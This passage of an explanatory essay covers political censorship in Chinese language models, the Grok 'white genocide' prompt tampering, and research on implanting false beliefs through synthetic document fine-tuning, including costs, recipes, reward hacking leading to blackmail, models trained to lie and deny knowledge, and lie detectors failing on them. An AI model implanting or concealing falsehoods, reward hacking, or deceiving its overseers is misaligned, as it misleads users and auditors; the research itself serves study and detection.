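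Some of the methods may have worked mainly by disrupting the censorship rather than by making the models more honest. Giving the models examples from random conversations, or fine-tuning them on ordinary instructions and replies, also made their answers more accurate. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that censorship training may lose its effect in long conversations. If so, the companies trained the official line into the most common situation, a single question from a user, and much less firmly into others. The misses in the earlier toy calculation would then cluster in those other situations.

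Censorship can also pass from one model to another through training text. When the researchers used replies written by DeepSeek for the same ordinary fine-tuning, the honesty scores fell. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1's censorship persists across languages and carries over to models distilled from it (trained on its output). But the censorship doesn't always carry over fully. Casademunt and colleagues considered testing a version of Llama, an American model, that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, but dropped it because it produced far fewer falsehoods than R1.

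The researchers deliberately kept only the tenth of the questions with the worst answers, so the rates in this study do not measure how often Qwen gives false answers in general, or even on Chinese politics. They also scored a refusal above a false statement, so the selection favored questions the model answered falsely over questions it refused.

The reference facts have a weakness too, because another language model generated them and a second model checked them. Most are easy to verify, such as the claim that Falun Gong's founder settled in the United States. Others are interpretations. One is that the lack of a transparent investigation into a 2019 police action in the Hong Kong metro deepened public suspicion. A Chinese official would dispute that, and a careful historian might too. But a few debatable items can't explain the gap between 43 and 94.

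### Whether a model can spot its own falsehoods

Casademunt and colleagues also asked the censored models to judge whether their own answers were false. They measured success by balanced accuracy, which is

(share of false answers flagged + share of true answers passed) / 2

The larger Qwen model flagged 80.9% of its false answers and passed 91.7% of its true ones, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, was 86.3%. Flagging everything or guessing at random would give 50%. GPT-4.1-mini got 91.8% on the same answers. The smaller model got 83.2%, compared with 96.3% for GPT-4.1-mini.

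The paper describes this as close to what an uncensored model can do, which is fair for the larger model. The gap was wider for the smaller model, mainly because it wrongly flagged 29% of its true answers. The task was somewhat easier than real use, because the researchers left out answers on which their measures of honesty disagreed.

These results depended on presenting the answer as if another model had written it. When the researchers asked for a confession instead, the larger model's balanced accuracy fell to 75%. The smaller model's fell to 34%, well below chance, because it admitted to errors in 52% of its true answers and only 21% of its false ones.

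The researchers also tried to detect falsehoods without asking the model anything. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The researchers trained their probes on 306 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair contained the same statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, but one followed an instruction to be accurate and the other an instruction to be inaccurate. Because the statement was the same, the probes had to learn from the model's internal response to the instruction.

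These probes carried over to the Chinese topics, with a balanced accuracy of 71% for the larger model and 83% for the smaller one. The larger model's probe wrongly flagged 43% of the true answers, while the smaller model's probe wrongly flagged only 3% but missed almost a third of the false ones. The training examples had nothing to do with China, but the test was not completely independent of the subject, because the researchers chose the best settings partly by looking at answers to the ten questions they had set aside for tuning.

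When the researchers changed the form of the request, the models supplied the missing facts, which they could not have done by recognizing only the tone of official language. The self-classification results alone can't rule out that explanation, because a classifier might succeed by tone without any access to the facts.

A Chinese company thus seems more like the Soviet army's mapmakers than the encyclopedia editors of 1991, because its model still holds much of the accurate version. But the army could lock its accurate maps in a safe, while the company publishes the accurate and false versions together in one file.

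### Grok and South Africa

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers questions in public on Musk's social network, X. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide," the false claim that white South Africans are victims of a genocide, and continued for several hours, often in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics.

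xAI explained that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had changed Grok's system prompt on X without authorization. The change directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic." Nobody had retrained the model, so the cause was just a few lines of text.

This falsehood came to light much faster than any of the historical ones. A censored Qwen model gives a false answer about Tiananmen only if someone raises a related subject, whereas Grok gave the South African claim to people asking about baseball, who could tell that something was wrong even if they knew nothing about South Africa. Whoever wrote the instruction had evidently failed to limit it to relevant questions.

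Grok's own replies were poor evidence of what had happened. According to SpaceDaily, when a user asked why it was obsessed with the subject, Grok replied that it was "instructed by my creators at xAI." But eWeek, citing CNBC, reports that Grok also denied having been programmed to promote the claim. The first reply was at least right that there was an instruction. The denial may have come after xAI removed the instruction, in which case Grok's prompt would have contained no record of it. A chatbot generates statements about its own instructions in the same way as any other text, so they need checking against other evidence.

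xAI's explanation is also hard to check. The company stated that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. It did not say who, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that it also didn't say what had happened to the people responsible. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had previously accused the country's politicians of "openly pushing for genocide of white people," so the instruction matched the owner's public views. That doesn't show that Musk ordered it. An employee who wanted to please him, or embarrass him, could have written the same lines.

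It was the second such incident that year. In February 2025, users reportedly found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI attributed that to an unauthorized change too (The Decoder, 2025). The February instruction was better designed than the one in May because it removed the evidence for a whole class of claims instead of putting a particular falsehood into Grok's answers, much like the creationist in Yudkowsky's essay who changes the rules of evidence. It could also affect only answers for which those sources mattered, so a question about baseball would not have revealed it, and users found it because they could read the system prompt.

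After the May incident, xAI promised additional checks and a 24-hour monitoring team, and it published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website that keeps a dated history of every change. This gives outsiders a record to compare with later versions, which Glavlit never did. But they still have to trust xAI, because they can't confirm that the published prompt is the one Grok is running, and the prompt doesn't show what xAI put into the training text.

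### Musk's plan to rewrite the training text

In June 2025, Musk wrote on X that xAI would use a new version of Grok to rewrite the entire body of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors, and would then retrain Grok on the result. He argued that models trained on uncorrected text absorb too much garbage.

This argument has some merit, because the web is full of errors, every developer filters its training text, and correcting a mistake is not falsification. But the post did not explain how Grok would distinguish errors from claims Musk disliked, and Grok would be judging the text using what it had learned from the same uncorrected sources.

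Such a rewrite would have a clear advantage over a system prompt for maintaining a falsehood, because a system prompt leaves the accurate version in the weights. Rewriting all the training text could in principle remove that version, and many of the claims that depend on it, before training. It would also make the errors less independent, because an omission or mistake Grok made in one document would probably recur in thousands of others. The original texts would still exist outside xAI, so anyone could compare them with Grok's answers.

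xAI launched a public encyclopedia written by Grok, Grokipedia, on October 27, 2025. Musk's case for it is that Wikipedia has a left-wing bias, and that Grokipedia aims at the whole truth even if it will never be perfect. Research gives the complaint some support. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites studies that found bias in many Wikipedia articles on US politics, with a direction that has changed over time. Critics have also argued that Wikipedia suffers from a narrow group of editors, who are mostly Western, young, white and male.

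Grokipedia was meant to correct Wikipedia, but it began largely as a copy of it. *What did Elon change?* (2025), the first full-scale comparison of the two, found that 56% of the Grokipedia articles in its dataset were derived from English Wikipedia and kept its license. These articles were on average 90% similar to the originals. Still, Grok wrote much of Grokipedia anew, unlike Ruwiki's editors, who left most of the pages they copied unchanged.

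Grokipedia's articles were much longer than English Wikipedia's and cited twice as many sources, with more academic and government pages and fewer news sites. But a smaller share of its sources were rated reliable. The comparison found 42 citations of the neo-Nazi website Stormfront and 34 of the conspiracy-theory site InfoWars, while English Wikipedia cited neither. These are tiny numbers for an entire encyclopedia. One of the two reliability measures also favored Wikipedia somewhat, because it used ratings from Wikipedia's own editors, who avoid citing sites they have rated unreliable.

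Grokipedia and Wikipedia differed less politically than either side's rhetoric suggests. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* reviews earlier research, including two studies that compared the encyclopedias' ideology. Both encyclopedias mostly framed subjects in a left-leaning way, but Grokipedia was modestly and consistently to the right of Wikipedia. All the earlier studies it reviews used version 0.1 of Grokipedia, and the articles in version 0.2 are much shorter.

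An average over many articles can also miss a few deliberate changes to important ones. In the articles Grokipedia copied from Wikipedia, a researcher can look for such changes line by line, as Trokhymovych and colleagues did with Ruwiki. The articles Grok wrote from scratch are harder to check. Wikipedia usually has an article on the same subject, but two separately written articles will differ in hundreds of ways, and a fact might be missing because of an instruction, a gap in the sources, or a different choice of what to include.

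## False facts implanted by training: do they hold under questioning?

The censored Chinese models kept much of the accurate version. A more thorough falsifier would try to change what the model treats as true. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) is an attempt to do this by fine-tuning a model on thousands of machine-written documents, all written as if a chosen claim were true.

Safety researchers developed SDF partly to see how a model behaves when it believes it is not being tested, which is hard to arrange if the model can recognize tests. They also build models with known false beliefs to check whether auditors can find them, and some have tried to overwrite dangerous technical knowledge with plausible errors. These uses all fail if the model is only pretending to believe the falsehood, so researchers have had to measure how well it holds. They say a model believes a claim if it answers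 and acts as though the claim were true, and they assume nothing about inner experience.

### Teaching a model to bake cakes at 450°F

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested SDF on 24 false claims. One claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C), when the usual temperature is 350°F (about 175°C).

The researchers first describe a world in which the claim is true, giving background, reasons and consequences over several paragraphs. In the cake world, bakers also use frozen butter and add olive oil, vinegar and boiling water to the batter. Writing the description settles some of the dependent claims in advance. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, for example, someone would have to decide whether a year was still the same length.

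A language model then turns the description into documents. It lists types of document, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, proposes specific documents of each type, and drafts them. Finally, it criticizes and rewrites each draft. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word).

Finally, the researchers mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tune the target model on everything, using the same method as its original training. The web pages and a short marker at the top of each synthetic document help keep the model from bringing up cakes in unrelated conversations.

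The documents for one claim came to about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to write, or $16 with a cheaper model, not including fine-tuning.

### Three ways to implant 24 claims

Slocum and colleagues sorted their claims into four classes, listed here from most to least plausible.

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | The United States never put its April 2025 tariffs into effect |
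| Earlier events | 5 | Kansas voters approved an anti-abortion amendment in August 2022 |
| Subtle technical errors | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Egregious errors | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |

At least one entry in the published list, on the June 2025 shooting of Minnesota lawmakers, is true. Presumably the list gives the true version by mistake.

In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues implanted one claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. They compared SDF with prompting and weight editing. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and used the most effective one. In weight editing, an algorithm looks for the part of the network that links a subject to a property and changes those weights directly. For example, an edit might link "the capital of France" to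 Rome instead of Paris.

Weight editing has difficulty updating claims that depend on the edited fact. Researchers were calling these further changes "ripple effects" by 2023. Most early tests checked whether an edited model could repeat the new fact and draw simple logical conclusions from it. Slocum and colleagues also examined more distant consequences and how the model responded when challenged. They use "belief depth" to mean how far an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge in use, under challenge and in the model's internal states.

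### From oven code to a maintenance budget

The easiest test of the cake claim is to ask the model what temperature to use. A harder one is to ask it to write code for a smart oven, where it has to choose a temperature without being reminded of the claim. The researchers also asked about safety procedures in commercial bakery kitchens. In the most indirect test, described in Slocum and colleagues' summary of their work, the model estimates a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. The false temperature should affect the estimate because running an oven hotter affects how long it lasts.

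A second language model classified each answer as fitting the false version or the true one. The researchers excluded answers that could fit either, so their results cover just the answers that fit only one.

Prompted models and SDF models passed these tests for most claims, though less reliably for the egregious ones. The SDF model trained on the false law of gravity applied it when estimating the chances of finding planets around other stars. SDF models trained only on English documents also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

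Weight editing did badly. It often implanted one detail of a story without the rest, and making many more edits didn't help. This is partly because the method works best on short, simple links, such as the one between France and its capital. A sentence about the margin by which Kansas passed an amendment needs more context, and the extra words interfere with the edit.

An SDF model, by contrast, works out many dependent claims when asked. It isn't clear that its answers agree with each other, because the judge compared each one only with the false story. A model that makes up details as it goes could easily give the same bakery two different budgets.

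### The vote in Kansas

Prompting failed when the researchers put pressure on the model. They warned it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and told it to answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the false claim. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

| | Indirect use | Self-scrutiny | Debate |
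|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Mostly succeeded | Belief fell sharply | Model often gave in |
| Weight editing | Mostly failed | Failed | Failed |
| SDF | Succeeded except on some egregious claims | Mostly held, except on egregious claims | Mostly held |

The published transcripts about Kansas show the difference between the prompted model and the SDF model. In August 2022, 59% of voters there rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. In the false version, the amendment passed 52% to 48%. After the warning about false training, the prompted model gave the real result, but the SDF model replied that the amendment had passed "according to verified information." In the debate, the prompted model eventually conceded its story was "indeed problematic," while the SDF model defended it to the end.

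The opponent in this debate was not very good, though. It argued that a four-point margin was too narrow for an abortion ban to take effect immediately, which is a weak objection, and it never mentioned that the amendment had lost. It also missed an easily checked error. The false story describes heavy turnout in "Camden County," a name the opponent repeated without comment, but Kansas has no such county.

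Contrary evidence weakened the implanted beliefs more than argument did. When Slocum and colleagues gave an SDF model a web search result with the full true account, its belief in the false one fell substantially. A search result with the false account also shifted the original model's belief, and for most types of claim the effect was about as strong. The models seem to accept whatever authoritative document they are given. A surviving copy of the true account threatens an implanted falsehood more than contradiction does, as is also the case with falsified printed records.

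### Believing or pretending

A model can pass many tests of belief by pretending. When a researcher instructed a model in its system prompt to pretend that a false claim about honey was true, the model scored 100% on all four tests in an earlier set.

Slocum and colleagues found two ways to tell a pretending model from an SDF model. The pretending model did well on direct questions but much worse when told to scrutinize its reasoning. In scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm, it also gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model did for subtle errors and past events. This is fairly good evidence that SDF does more than teach a model to pretend, at least for claims that are not absurd.

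The gravity model shows what happens with a less plausible claim. Under Newton's law, the force between two masses is

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

so doubling the distance *r* cuts the force to a quarter. The false version has *r*³ instead, which would cut it to an eighth. The SDF model used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it correctly identified the law as false.

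The model had evidently kept the accurate version of the law of gravity, and the type of request determined which version it used. An inspector who asked it only to solve physics problems would have concluded that the implantation had worked. A yes or no answer to whether this model believes in inverse-cube gravity doesn't seem useful, which is a good reason to talk about belief depth.

### Thinking for longer

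Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model would discover the falsehood if it had longer to think. They ran the test with six of the claims on Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They told it to take up to 30 steps, or to imagine that it had a whole working day, and they also forced it to use a fixed number of tokens. In every case they asked it to think critically and look for contradictions.

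None of these methods consistently weakened the false beliefs. In one transcript, the model described 350°F as common advice for cakes but still recommended 450°F. The model switched between the true and false versions partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. For the more plausible claims, most of these switches were from the true version to the false one.

The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, or around two pages of text, because the model only repeated itself after that. The result therefore does not cover models that can reason productively for much longer. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training gives models little reason to question their own beliefs. If so, longer reasoning would not help unless the training changed.

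### What made the documents work

The researchers began with a poor set of documents that contained inconsistencies, vague references to the claim, and unfilled blanks where a name should have been. They then improved one feature at a time. Making the documents agree with the description of the false world helped a lot, and so did stating the claim more clearly. Surprisingly, making the documents look more realistic helped much less.

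Attributing the claim to famous institutions, to invented ones or to nobody made no real difference. The original Llama model rated many of the documents as obviously synthetic when asked, but it still learned from them. Even labeling each document at the top as fake and from "Makebelievistan" weakened only the egregious beliefs. A developer who uses SDF can mostly ignore flaws equivalent to the brown paper and clumsy retouching that Soviet censors had to worry about.

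The researchers also tested variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how many different instructions they used to generate them. With little variety, the model answered direct questions about the claim just as well, but it did much worse on indirect ones. Paraphrasing a falsehood thousands of times teaches a model to repeat it, but to get the false temperature into the oven code, the developer needs documents that use the claim in many contexts.

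Beliefs usually began to appear with 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. At $80 for 20 million tokens, that much text costs $4 to $20. Adding more documents continued to strengthen belief in egregious claims and on harder tests. For one egregious claim, about a supposed programming custom, belief on open-ended questions was 80% after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50% after the same amount of training on 2,000 repeated documents.

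The best predictor of success was how plausible the claim was to the model before training. Slocum and colleagues measured this as the probability the original model assigned to the false answer when given one true and one false option. This probability explained nearly 60% of the variation in success among the 24 claims on most tests. The model's own plausibility ratings, on a scale of 1 to 10, predicted success less well. A developer can therefore use the probabilities, rather than the ratings, to estimate how hard a falsehood will be to implant before paying for any documents.

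### One model for any false claim

SDF requires a new round of training for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe whatever claim an operator put in a marked part of its system prompt. They generated about 10,000 false claims on 31 subjects and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, on documents about those claims. Each document came after a prompt stating its claim, so the model could learn to treat any claim in that position as true.

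The researchers then tested the model on claims that had not appeared in training. One was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. They might test this indirectly by asking for a travel itinerary suited to the altitude of Canada's capital. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the claim and never cited the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning.

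On simple questions, the original model's belief rate was 0.09. It rose to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and to 0.86 after training on 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 claims, the rate rose by about 0.1 for each tenfold increase. Belief rates for claims from two public collections followed the same trend but were lower.

Part of the increase came from the model no longer citing the prompt as its source. In a smaller experiment, the original model went along with the false claim in 30% of its answers, including 8% where it did not cite the prompt. After training on 40 claims with 500 documents each, it went along in 57% of its answers, including 32% where it did not cite the prompt. Someone who wants to deceive a model's users would care about how often it leaves out the source, but a model that attributes a claim to its instructions may be just as willing to act on it.

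The beliefs were weaker when a user pushed back. The user first asked about the claim, then told the model that reliable sources contradicted it, and finally said that authoritative references stated the opposite. The new model maintained the claim better than a model with an ordinary prompt, but not as well as an SDF model trained on that claim. Egregious claims were hard to maintain, as before. Claims about events after the training data ended were also hard to maintain, although they had been among the easiest to implant with ordinary SDF. The model had no earlier knowledge of such events, so it tended to attribute them to the prompt.

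Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding the model for acting on the claim without mentioning its source. This raised the belief rate further, to the level of ordinary SDF on some tests. They warn that the model may just have learned not to mention the prompt, because they trained it on nearly the same thing they measured.

### Effects on neighboring beliefs

An implanted claim should change related beliefs and leave the rest alone, but it often does neither reliably. A researcher tested this on two small Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, using a linear probe to estimate the probability that each model treated a statement as true. After training on the cake documents, the estimate for the cake claim rose from 0.27 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.09 to 0.47 in the larger one. For related statements, it rose from 0.48 to 0.75 in the smaller model but hardly changed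 in the larger one.

The larger model was not always so selective. When the implanted claim was that arithmetic gives different results in different places, its estimates for related statements rose too. In the smaller model, the change tended to spread more widely and also affected unrelated beliefs. The test used only 20 statements of each type per claim, so this difference between the larger and smaller models may not hold more generally.

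Training on false claims also narrowed the gap between the probe's readings for plainly true and plainly false statements. In the 8-billion-weight model, the average gap fell from 0.88 to about 0.73. Fine-tuning on ordinary dialogues barely changed it, but fine-tuning on mathematics reduced it to 0.75. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from training on unusual text, whether or not it is false.

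Sutradhar and Roger measured the problem in a different way. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional and calculated

average probability of "real" for real things − average probability of "real" for fictional things

A perfect score is 1, and 0 means that the model cannot tell real things from fictional ones. The fictional things included Hogwarts, which the models had learned about, and an invented Ondari River, which they had not. Models trained by ordinary SDF on a single claim lost much of this ability, while the model trained on many claims kept most of it. Perhaps that model learned to confine falsehoods to the marked part of its prompt, whereas the others had no such boundary.

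### Unwanted mentions and lost abilities

SDF can also make a model bring up the implanted claim when nobody asked about it. Slocum and colleagues trained one model on a false account of the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When a user wanted help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, the model added a character reading Relyvrio's trial results. Grok made a similar mistake when it brought up South Africa to baseball fans, though a system prompt caused that.

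A marker at the start of each training document helps keep the model from bringing up the implanted claim unprompted. The researchers train the model on the text that follows the marker, but not to produce the marker itself. The model learns to talk about the claim after seeing the marker, which never appears in normal use, and it still absorbs the claim. This works well but not perfectly, and sometimes it also keeps the model from using the claim where it is relevant. Other researchers found that their models could recall an implanted fact when asked but did not use it on tasks, so they removed the marker and some of the ordinary web text from the training data.

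Even with these precautions, Slocum and colleagues could often expose the claim by asking the model whether it held any surprising beliefs. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" far more often than ordinary web pages, apparently because the model that wrote them presented the false claims as remarkable discoveries to make them convincing. An auditor could ask this question without a surviving copy or any idea of what the falsehood was about.

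The writing model also repeats certain names and phrases. One team found the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in its synthetic documents. The team then gave the model lists of names and phrases to avoid and supplied random names instead. Repetition reduces the variety that makes SDF work and could help an outsider recognize the training text.

Some models lose general ability. The same team saw lower scores on tests of knowledge and instruction-following. One large open-weight model failed to stop at the end of 2% to 10% of its answers and trailed off into random text, while another almost never did. Sutradhar and Roger found no measurable loss on three standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic. The damage evidently depends on the model and the training recipe, so it is a possible but unreliable sign of tampering.

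### Beliefs that change little else

Later experiments suggest that a model can express an implanted belief consistently without behaving as the developer expected. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in a test, such as by ending a program before the test can check it. Models that learn this in training can start misbehaving in unrelated ways, such as blackmail. Telling a model during that training that reward hacking is acceptable in this case largely prevents the wider misbehavior.

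Jose and Stastny tried to give the model the same message in advance. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The documents contained about 200 million tokens, ten times as many as Slocum and colleagues used for each claim. The model then passed the tests of belief. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own attempts.

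The researchers next trained the model on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, where reward hacking earned a high score. Afterward, it behaved worse than a model that had never seen the documents. On their combined measure of misbehavior, the four runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, and the five without them scored 0.25 to 0.36. There are 126 ways to choose four runs out of nine, so if the documents made no difference, the chance of those four having the highest scores would be 1 in 126, or about 0.8%.

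In another experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views, and those views did appear after the same kind of training. They conclude that SDF is better at adding a new association than at overriding an old one. The model had presumably learned in its original training that cheating goes with other bad behavior, and the documents did not remove that link.

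This result is consistent with those on cakes and Kansas, because Slocum and colleagues did not train their models further. Whether reward hacking is acceptable is also more of a value judgment than a fact. But the result shows that questioning can miss an important failure, since the false belief seemed secure in conversation but did not have the intended effect on what the model learned next.

Other work has found a similar gap without any further training. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, describes models trained on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. The training changed their answers to directly related questions, but not their answers to loosely related ones or their behavior on practical tasks. *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* reports that a model readily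 accepted invented research from 2027 showing that AIs are moral persons, but that its behavior in other contexts changed little.

The type of claim may explain much of the difference from Slocum and colleagues' results. Oven code needs a temperature, and a model that treats the cake claim as true has an obvious one to use. It is much less clear what a model should do differently on an unrelated task after reading about factory farming.

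### Whether stronger models will be harder to deceive

Slocum and colleagues found some evidence that SDF will keep working as models improve. They implanted six claims in models with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights, and the larger models believed them at least as strongly as the smaller ones. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, which they trained on synthetic conversations because they couldn't use documents, the largest model had the strongest false beliefs. This is probably because larger models learn more from the same amount of text, including false text.

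Teaching a model about SDF didn't protect it from implanted beliefs either. The researchers trained one on 40,000 paraphrases of an article explaining the method, then implanted the false claims as usual. The beliefs were just as strong as without that training.

Sutradhar and Roger are less optimistic about deceiving future models. They point out that more capable models have stronger prior beliefs, are better at examining their own states, and may be more likely to notice when a claim conflicts with what they have learned. They did not test this, since their models had only 7 billion to 27 billion weights, but it fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that a claim is harder to implant when the model considers it unlikely beforehand. For example, a stronger model that has learned more about Roman concrete should find the methane story less plausible from the start.

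An experiment by Slocum and colleagues suggests how a model might resist implanted falsehoods. They trained models on conversations whose system prompt said that a set of facts was false and told the model to pretend otherwise. When they removed the prompt, the models stopped giving the false answers. The researchers think the training had changed how the models played a role rather than what they treated as true. A future model that recognized synthetic documents and treated them as fiction might be protected in the same way. But ordinary warnings that documents were fake had little effect on plausible claims, so recognizing the falsehood would not be enough alone.

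The evidence favors Slocum and colleagues for the models they tested, but those are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The number of weights is also only a rough guide to how well a model checks its beliefs. Training that rewarded models for finding errors in their own knowledge could change the result, as Slocum and colleagues note.

Greater ability would probably help most with the egregious and technical claims, which conflict with many other things a model has learned. It would help much less with an invented event from after the training data ends, because even a very capable model would have nothing in memory that contradicts it and would have to look the event up.

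## What an implanted falsehood leaves inside the model

Questioning a model shows only how it answers. Researchers who have the weights can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They have used activations to check whether a model treats an implanted claim as true, and to discover that someone has implanted one.

### How a linear probe reaches a verdict

Researchers usually examine this with a linear probe. To train a truth probe, they take statements they know to be true or false, record the model's activations for each statement at one layer, or stage of processing, and choose the multipliers for those activations that best separate the true statements from the false ones. The probes for the censored Chinese models were instead trained using instructions to be accurate or inaccurate.

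Slocum and colleagues trained their main probe on 200 statements that assigned real things to categories, such as the true statement that the Colombian airline Líneas Aéreas La Urraca is a company or the false one that it is a plant. None of the statements was about baking. If this probe classifies the claim about 450°F cakes as true, the model's activations for that claim are more like its activations for the true statements about categories than for the false ones.

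That resemblance may not amount to belief. True statements also tend to be more probable as text and to fit better with what came before them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may detect coherence or likelihood instead of truth.

### Lying and holding a false belief

A model that recommends 450°F may represent the claim as false and state it anyway, or it may represent the claim as true. Most researchers define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, so only the first case is a lie. Even a perfect lie detector would not flag the second, just as it would have cleared a Soviet schoolteacher who sincerely taught that the Germans had shot the Polish officers at Katyn.

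A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green might be lying, might have come to believe the claim, or might have learned the sentence as a reflex, with no internal sense that it is false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) give this example in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute. They surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

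One such family had learned to assume that the user was a woman, or in other versions a man, and to deny knowing it. When Cooney and colleagues gave the earlier "female" version new tasks in which the user's sex mattered, it assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. They then trained 13 models using only examples in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the hidden belief. These models carried the belief into new tasks more reliably. For instance, one used the feminine "allée" when asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, but still denied knowing the user's sex when asked directly.

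Lie detectors did much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 85% | 52% |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Classifier on replies to unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

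A language model that read the written reasoning scored 82%, but the researchers had selected for models that wrote their beliefs down. The second probe was 85% accurate on models that were only told to hide the user's sex, so the training probably caused its decline. The other two detectors were close to chance on those models too, which suggests that they couldn't detect this kind of lie at all. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

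Testing a lie detector properly requires a model that is known to be lying, but confirming that a model is lying is itself a kind of lie detection. A belief is harder to verify when the model hides it well. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests using beliefs that affect the model's behavior beyond what it asserts, as in the French translation.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) takes a simpler approach, asking an ordinary assistant each question five times and keeping only the questions it answers accurately. If the same model contradicts those answers while playing a role, the paper counts it as lying. This seems reasonable for role-play, but it would not work for a successful implant. The cake model's ordinary answer is already 450°F, so the procedure would discard the question.

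### Two probe tests on implanted claims

Slocum and colleagues tested their main probe on multiple-choice questions about the implanted claims. They paired each question with the accurate answer and with the false one, and counted how often the probe classified the accurate answer as false and the false answer as true. It did so for most of the claims implanted by SDF, but not for the most egregious ones. By this measure, the model had come to represent most of the implanted falsehoods as true.

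However, the probe gave similar results for models given the false claim only in a system prompt. Those models gave up the claim when challenged, so the probe can read a claim as "true" when the model is only going along with it for the moment. When the researchers added the warning that the model had been trained on something false, the readings fell more for the prompted models than for the SDF models, which matched the pattern in their answers. The probe was also less accurate on ordinary conversations, where it misclassified many statements even in the original model.

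In a second, stricter test, the researchers looked for any single direction in the activations (one set of multipliers) that could separate implanted falsehoods from things the model really knew. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, and also tested 20 subjects on which they had implanted nothing. A probe has thousands of multipliers to adjust, so it can separate a small set of examples by accident. To guard against this, they trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out.

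These probes identified most of the false claims, including some that the first probe would probably have accepted. But they missed every claim about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five claims about earlier events. The researchers could not distinguish the missed claims from ordinary knowledge with a linear probe, at least at the layer they examined. A more complex classifier, or one that combined several layers, might succeed.

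### Whether the probe detects disbelief or style

The false claims that the stricter probes detected are harder to interpret than the ones they missed. An implanted claim might look different because the model represents it as less likely to be true, or because it came from machine-written text at the end of training. Similarly, a reader could tell from the browner pages in the Roosevelt volume that a binder had added them later, but not which biography was more accurate.

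This is why Slocum and colleagues also implanted 20 true claims, which a probe that recognized only synthetic text would wrongly flag. When they trained the probe without these true claims, it detected more of the false claims about earlier events, though it still largely failed to detect two of the five. SDF therefore leaves some trace in the model whether the claim is true or false.

They also examined one of these probes with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many patterns, each tending to respond to one kind of text. As one would hope, the patterns for conspiracy theories and false geography, such as Toronto being the capital of Canada, counted against a claim. But a pattern for hypothetical situations, such as a snail crawling around the moon, also counted against a claim, and patterns for normal or conventional things counted in its favor.

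The last of these probably reflects how often the synthetic documents express surprise. The true implanted claims would control for this only if the model that wrote the documents had described them as equally surprising. A probe that detects an implanted claim from such wording could be very useful to an auditor, but it would not show that the model being probed disbelieves the claim.

Asking a model to identify the falsehood has the same weakness. The researchers told some SDF models that they had recently learned something false, told others that they had recently learned something true, and asked each model what it was. The models named the implanted subject about equally often in both cases. The subject was evidently prominent in the model, but the answers didn't depend on whether the model represented it as false.

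### Comparing the model with its earlier version

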